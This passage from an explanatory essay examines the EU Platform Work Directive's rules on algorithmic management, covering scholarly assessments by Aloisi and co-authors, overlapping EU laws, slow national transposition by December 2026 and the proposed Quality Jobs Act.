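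The case law mostly supports them. Wray reports Hießl's count of European rulings on the status of people working through platforms, up to February 2024. Courts found them to be employees of the platform in 508 cases, nearly three-quarters of the total, and self-employed in 143. Another 38 rulings put them in a third category between the two, and 11 treated them as temporary agency workers. "Sufficient" is still too strong a word, because a fifth of the rulings went the other way and people who sue are not a random sample of platform workers.

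Managing people by algorithm also doesn't by itself make them employees under the directive. A company is a digital labour platform only if it uses automated monitoring or decision-making systems, so if their use alone made people employees, nobody could be self-employed on a platform. The definitions of these systems cover very different degrees of control. Wray notes that even a GPS tracker or a working-time recorder can count as an automated monitoring system. A translator who sets her own prices on a website that collects ratings is monitored, but she is controlled less than a courier who loses shifts for refusing orders.

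The directive doesn't indicate how much algorithmic control is compatible with self-employment. A platform might therefore argue that its couriers must be contractors because it follows all the rules for managing contractors by software. A courier has a good reply under Article 4, which makes her status depend on the facts, expressly including the use of automated systems, whatever her contract calls her. The proposal had a similar clause, so "self-defeating" was an exaggeration even in 2022.

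Excluding the self-employed from the algorithmic management rules would have been worse for them, because a courier misclassified as self-employed would have had to win her case for employee status before she could get the information she needed to win it. Aloisi and Georgiou wanted stronger data rights for all workers, on platforms or elsewhere, so Aloisi was not asking for the self-employed to be excluded.

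The best counterargument is his own point, made with Potocka-Sionek, that disclosure can help a courier prove her status. Suppose a courier's contract says she may refuse any order, but the platform's description of its system shows that refusals cause her to lose evening slots. That penalty is a fact indicating control, and the directive's preamble mentions punitive measures as one form control can take. If the description is vague, the court can order the platform to hand over more information. Zografidis also expects the transparency rules to make some signs of control easier to establish.

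Platforms may respond by loosening their control. De Stefano and Aloisi would welcome this, as long as the autonomy is real. But a platform might only rewrite its documents, for example by calling evening slots a bonus for couriers who accept every order while still withholding them from couriers who refuse some.

### A collective voice for the self-employed

De Stefano and Aloisi warned in December 2021 that transparency might achieve little for self-employed people without collective representation. A courier acting alone can do little to change an algorithm, even with a description of it. Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek called the exclusion of self-employed people from information and consultation "one of the most troubling limitations" of the proposed directive, and wanted the final text to correct it.

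Article 15 of the directive partly corrects this by letting representatives of self-employed people obtain the platform's data-protection impact assessment, a full description of its systems and the results of its evaluations. They can also request a review of a decision on behalf of the person it affects. The platform must ask for their views on the impact assessment, but it does not have to consult them before introducing a new system, pay for an expert to advise them or involve them in the evaluation it carries out every two years.

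The self-employed have therefore gained substantial collective rights to information but very limited rights to consultation. In *The EU Platform Work Directive. What's new, what's missing, what's next?*, Aloisi and Rainone (2024) say that the directive grants the self-employed collective rights, which somewhat overstates what it gives them.

Article 15 also applies only to the protection of personal data. A union could argue that nearly every automated decision about a courier, including decisions about her pay, involves her personal data, but platforms will probably prefer a narrower reading. Wray reports that the Commission's expert group accepts that everyone may join a union but lets each country decide whether that union can represent self-employed people under the directive. Countouris and Rainone have argued that international labour conventions bar countries from denying people collective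 bargaining because of their contractual status.

Competition law used to be a further obstacle. It treats a self-employed person as a business, so couriers who agree on minimum fees can look like a cartel. In 2014, the Court of Justice made an exception for the falsely self-employed. The Commission went further in September 2022. Under its guidelines, the ban on cartels does not cover agreements on working conditions between platforms and self-employed people who work alone. These are only guidelines, but the directive's preamble refers to them, and Article 25 requires countries to encourage collective bargaining in platform work. A union of self-employed couriers can therefore try to negotiate an agreement about the algorithm, but the directive does not oblige the platform to consult the union before changing the software.

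## How does Aloisi judge the final text, and what has become of it?

Aloisi judges the adopted directive favourably. He and various co-authors have treated it as a real advance, though one that gave workers too little collective power, and as a model for a law covering every workplace. The directive's effect now depends on national governments, and only four of the 27 member states had reportedly transposed it by the deadline of 2 December 2026.

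### The verdicts of 2024 and 2025

Writing in Social Europe in March 2024, Aloisi and De Stefano called the text "a good compromise", but thought the presumption of employment could have been stronger and the algorithmic management chapter could have led to full collective bargaining rights. They still considered that chapter the most promising part of the directive and saw the limits on data collection as its breakthrough.

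Their second reservation is that the directive encourages bargaining but only requires platforms to consult. When a platform consults, it must hear what workers' representatives think of a new ranking system, but it can then introduce the system anyway. In bargaining, the two sides try to reach an agreement, and workers can usually strike if the talks fail.

Aloisi and De Stefano expected platforms either to give people real autonomy or to employ them. They pointed out, without giving figures, that a handful of food delivery companies already employed their couriers, in most cases profitably. They also foresaw a third response, in which platforms would hire through intermediaries or resort to undeclared work.

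The policy brief that Aloisi and Rainone wrote later in 2024 was also positive, listing the presumption, clearer rules on algorithms and data, stronger collective rights and robust enforcement as concrete advances. They saw the extension of labour rights to the self-employed as one of the first steps towards redesigning labour law. But they worried about how much the directive left to national legislators, and urged unions, employers and labour advocates to prevent "fragmented, burdensome and ineffective regimes".

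Aloisi, Potocka-Sionek and Ratti (2025), in *Straddling Two Horses*, describe the directive as a unique combination of digital and social regulation. Social regulation protects people because they depend on an employer, while digital regulation attaches duties to a technology or to data and protects whoever is affected. This combination is why the health and safety rules leave out self-employed couriers. Aloisi, Potocka-Sionek and Ratti think the directive matters for EU law well beyond platforms and leaves several questions about the regulation of work open.

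### Four laws for one practice

In 2022, Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek feared that the algorithmic management chapter would become one more piece of a "patchy jigsaw". Four EU laws now cover parts of the same practice:

| Law | Whom it protects | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (2016) | Anyone whose personal data a company processes | Use of the data, and decisions made solely by software | Unreasonable targets or schedules that break no data rule |
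| Regulation on platforms' business users (2019) | Self-employed people who reach consumers through an online intermediary | The main parameters behind rankings, among other things | Employees |
| AI Act (2024) | People affected by high-risk AI, including AI used to hire, assign work or evaluate | Human oversight and transparency | Software that does not count as AI |
| Platform Work Directive (2024) | People who work through platforms | Monitoring and decision-making systems | Everyone else |

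Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek expected two problems from this overlap. The first is uncertainty, because a courier's position in a ranking might fall under several of these laws, each with its own definitions and enforcement authorities. The second is arbitrage, where a company arranges its affairs so that the least demanding rules apply. A platform might present its couriers as business users to escape the directive's right to an explanation. A warehouse operator might use a simple program with fixed rules, such as one that makes workers lose a shift after three late arrivals, and argue that the program isn't AI.

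They also asked why a narrow chapter should succeed if the existing laws together were failing to protect people. The adopted text is a partial answer, because it closes a specific gap in the GDPR by covering decisions that software merely supports. The overlap remains, but for a courier it mostly means having more than one law to rely on. People whom only one or two of the laws protect have the most to lose.

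For them, the AI Act's protections have also been delayed. The Act classes many employment uses of AI as high-risk, and the duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Why platform workers may be better protected than others

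A warehouse worker's scanner might record the seconds between one item and the next. Software compares her with her colleagues and proposes a warning, which her manager considers and signs. If a platform suspended a courier's account in the same way, it would have to give the courier written reasons and reconsider the decision on request. The directive gives the warehouse worker no such rights. The GDPR's restriction on automated decisions doesn't help her either, because her manager actually made the decision.

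Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek called this outcome paradoxical in 2022, and predicted that gig workers would enjoy stronger protections than "ordinary" workers. Yet in the introduction to the same article, they describe the proposed protection as close to what regular employees already had under ordinary rules on monitoring and consultation. The two statements are compatible only because the prediction rested on a fear that the AI Act would override stricter national laws on technology at work. The loss of those laws would have been serious, because the draft Act let developers largely certify their own systems.

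That fear did not come true. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026) reports that the Commission, in its March 2026 answer to the European Parliament, confirmed that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act prevents countries from having rules more favourable to workers. In Germany, for instance, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors staff, which is more than the directive gives couriers. The warehouse worker also has a recognised employment contract, which brings protections that many couriers are still fighting for.

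In the March 2024 article, Aloisi and De Stefano made a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that platform workers could have stronger *data protection* rights than workers in conventional sectors. This is true of the bans on predicting strikes or inferring someone's health, and of the right to have a human decide on a suspension. In practice, the size of the gap depends on the country.

### The directive as a pilot

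Aloisi and De Stefano concluded that the directive could serve as a "pilot" for a broader law on technology at work. The Commission had already suggested, in its second consultation document of 2021, that rules tailored to platforms could lead to a broader approach to AI in the labour market. Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek took this up in 2022 and called the proposal an imperfect "experiment", whose positive results could prompt parallel measures for everyone managed by software. They added that it was not an experiment in the technical sense, partly because it had no time limit.

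The number of people affected is a strong argument for a general law. The Commission estimated in 2021 that 72 to 101 million people were exposed to algorithmic management, at least to some extent, around three times its estimate for platform work. According to newer EU research cited in ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems*, 42 per cent of EU workers are exposed, and the share is expected to reach 55.5 per cent within five years. The EU has roughly 200 million workers, so 42 per cent is about 84 million, near the middle of the older range. Both figures include people whose software does very little, so they are better evidence of how common the practice is than of how many people it harms.

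In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that data protection law is not enough because a system can comply with the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets. They cite a study by Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, in which algorithmic performance monitoring is associated with more job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. This association doesn't show that monitoring software causes these problems, since firms that put their staff under pressure may also be more likely to buy it.

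Others have reached a similar conclusion. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a policy brief based on the work of a team led by the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl, finds that existing workplace law leaves the harms of these systems largely unaddressed and sets out eight options for regulating them. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) wants the directive's algorithmic management rights extended to all workers. It also wants workers' representatives to be able to use a data expert for all of these rights, whereas the directive provides one only for information and consultation.

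The word "pilot" is the weak point, because people run pilots to find out whether something works, and Aloisi and De Stefano published their latest article two days before the directive's rules were due to apply. Lawmakers can learn from how the EU drafted the directive, but they can't yet know whether couriers will ask for reviews or whether the reviews will change anything. One could reasonably answer that 84 million people shouldn't have to wait for the results, but then the argument for a general law rests on the harm algorithmic management does, and the directive is useful mainly as a model for drafting one.

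### Durri's harsher verdict

Durri (2025) argues in *'Connecting the dots' between the Platform Work Directive and the existing EU social acquis* that the directive is a step in the right direction but fails to integrate protections already in EU labour law. (The "social acquis" is the existing body of EU law on work and social rights.) Durri compares the directive with three older ones, on fixed-term work (1999), working time (2003) and transparent and predictable working conditions (2019). In Durri's view, the available protections are scattered and incomplete, which makes them less effective in practice.

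Working time illustrates the problem. If a courier establishes that she is an employee, EU law limits her average working week to 48 hours, including overtime. But she may spend hours logged in and waiting for orders, and the Platform Work Directive doesn't settle whether those hours count. The 2019 directive lets workers with unpredictable schedules refuse an assignment that comes without reasonable notice, and the employer may not penalise them for it. But no rule in the algorithmic management chapter requires the platform to build that right into its ranking system.

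The older directives apply to any employee, whether or not the new one repeats them, so the courier hasn't lost any rights. But no single law applies those rights to work through an app. She may have to go to court to find out how the directives fit together, and few couriers can afford that. The criticism is therefore a fair comment on how usable the law is. It applies less to the self-employed, whom the three older directives don't cover.

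Durri's complaint resembles Aloisi's complaint about overlapping laws, but Durri's concerns labour law and Aloisi's mostly concerns digital law. Aloisi wants another EU law, while Durri places some hope in national legislators, who can go beyond the directive's minimum, and in an International Labour Organization convention on platform work that was still in preparation in 2025.

### Four countries out of 27

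National legislators have so far given little reason for that hope. EUobserver reported on 3 December that only four member states had met the deadline for implementing the directive (Stawiska, 2026). A Hungarian summary of that report lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026). About ten more had finished consulting unions and employers or had published work plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive.

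Two days earlier, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted only three countries, not including Lithuania. Lithuania may have finished at the last moment, or the two counts may use different standards for completion. Simet and Bacciarelli found that about half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation, and that France was still drafting its bill.

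Support for the directive in Brussels did not reliably predict which member states would be on time. Of the four that were, Estonia and Lithuania had objected to the deal of December 2023, and so had Italy by one count. Spain, which had found the final presumption too weak, is not among the four, and neither is Belgium, which brokered the final text.

Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, report that Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, was still asking the government in the autumn for a draft bill before the deadline and saw an "urgent need for action". It suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher support such a ban on subcontracted labour because they see subcontracting as a structural problem in German food delivery.

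Aloisi and De Stefano had predicted this use of intermediaries in March 2024. It also complicates the algorithmic management rules. If a subcontractor employs the courier while the platform's app assigns her orders, each company can refer her to the other when she asks for an explanation. Article 3 of the directive requires countries to give people hired through intermediaries the same level of protection as those hired directly by a platform, but lets each country decide how.

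If a country misses the deadline, a courier there generally can't sue a platform for breaching the directive, because a directive can't by itself impose duties on a private company. Judges there still have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the courier may be able to claim damages from the state. The GDPR still protects her in the meantime. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It can take countries that fail to do so to the Court of Justice, which can fine them.

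Aloisi and Rainone had warned of fragmented regimes, but so far the more visible problem is delay. A courier's rights already depend on which country she works in, though that difference should shrink as more countries pass laws to transpose the directive. Lasting fragmentation is more likely for the presumption, where each country decides which facts count, than for the algorithmic management chapter, whose detailed articles leave less room for variation. Stawiska reports unions' concern that some countries plan to use transposition to weaken existing labour law. The directive forbids countries from using it as a reason to lower the general level of protection, but that ban would have to be enforced.

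### The Quality Jobs Act

The broader law that Aloisi wants has been on the Commission's agenda since September 2024. That month, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked Roxana Mînzatu, the incoming commissioner for social affairs, for "an initiative on algorithmic management", according to Social Europe's *Open letter algorithmic management and the future of work in Europe*. Parliament later formally requested a law, based on a report by the Polish member Andrzej Buła.

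The Commission's answer of 10 March 2026 committed it to very little. It promised to respond with "a legislative act", but made this subject to the outcome of its consultation with unions and employers. It also stressed enforcing existing rules and said that any new measure should avoid duplicating the GDPR and the AI Act. A parliamentary source speaking to Agence Europe called the answer "real doublespeak".

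The overlap that worried Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek in 2022 has thus become a reason for the Commission to do less. The concern is reasonable, because a general workplace law would add a fifth set of overlapping rules unless its drafters coordinated it with the other four. But the Commission concedes in its answer that the GDPR and the AI Act only partly cover algorithmic management, since the GDPR applies only to personal data and the AI Act only to systems that meet its definition of AI.

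The Commission plans to put its rules on algorithmic management into a package called the Quality Jobs Act. It opened the second round of consultation in July. Angene (2026), in *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, lists five priority areas:

- algorithmic management and AI at work
- health and safety
- workers' rights in subcontracting chains
- fair digital and green transitions
- enforcement and the role of unions and employers

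In August it was still unclear whether the Commission would propose new measures in all five, or what legal form they would take. Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, told Demokraatti in November that she feared the political climate would weaken the rules (*Pomoni on algoritmi*, 2026).

In their November article, Aloisi and De Stefano set out what they want from the act. Employers would have to disclose which systems they use and what data and criteria shape important decisions. They would also have to assess a system's risks before introducing it and while using it, and suspend it if it proved harmful. Intrusive surveillance and monitoring of union activity would be illegal. Workers could demand an independent human review, and employers would remain responsible for software they bought from someone else.

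Much of this comes from the directive, but some of it goes further. The directive lets platforms review their own decisions, which is one of its main weaknesses, and Aloisi and De Stefano address it by demanding independent review. They also want collective bargaining over the introduction and design of these systems, which they had found lacking in March 2024. They argue that workers who hear about a system only shortly before the employer installs it have no real influence on it.

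As evidence that participation is beneficial, they cite an experiment that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ran in three German firms. Consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from the technology and improved job quality. The sample is small, and the experiment tested consultation, so it doesn't show that bargaining would do better. The EU treaties are another obstacle, because their article on working conditions excludes pay, the right of association and the right to strike.

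A law for conventional employment would also leave some people out. In 2022, Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek questioned why self-employed people on platforms should have rights that other independent contractors lack. A freelance translator whose client monitors her with software, outside any platform, would still have little protection beyond the GDPR.

Mînzatu hoped that the Commission would adopt the Quality Jobs Act in early December 2026. As of 5 December, there were no reports that it had. The Commission would only be adopting a proposal, which Parliament and the Council would then have to negotiate. The Platform Work Directive took five years to get from proposal to transposition deadline. At that pace, the warehouse worker would get her new rights in about December 2031.
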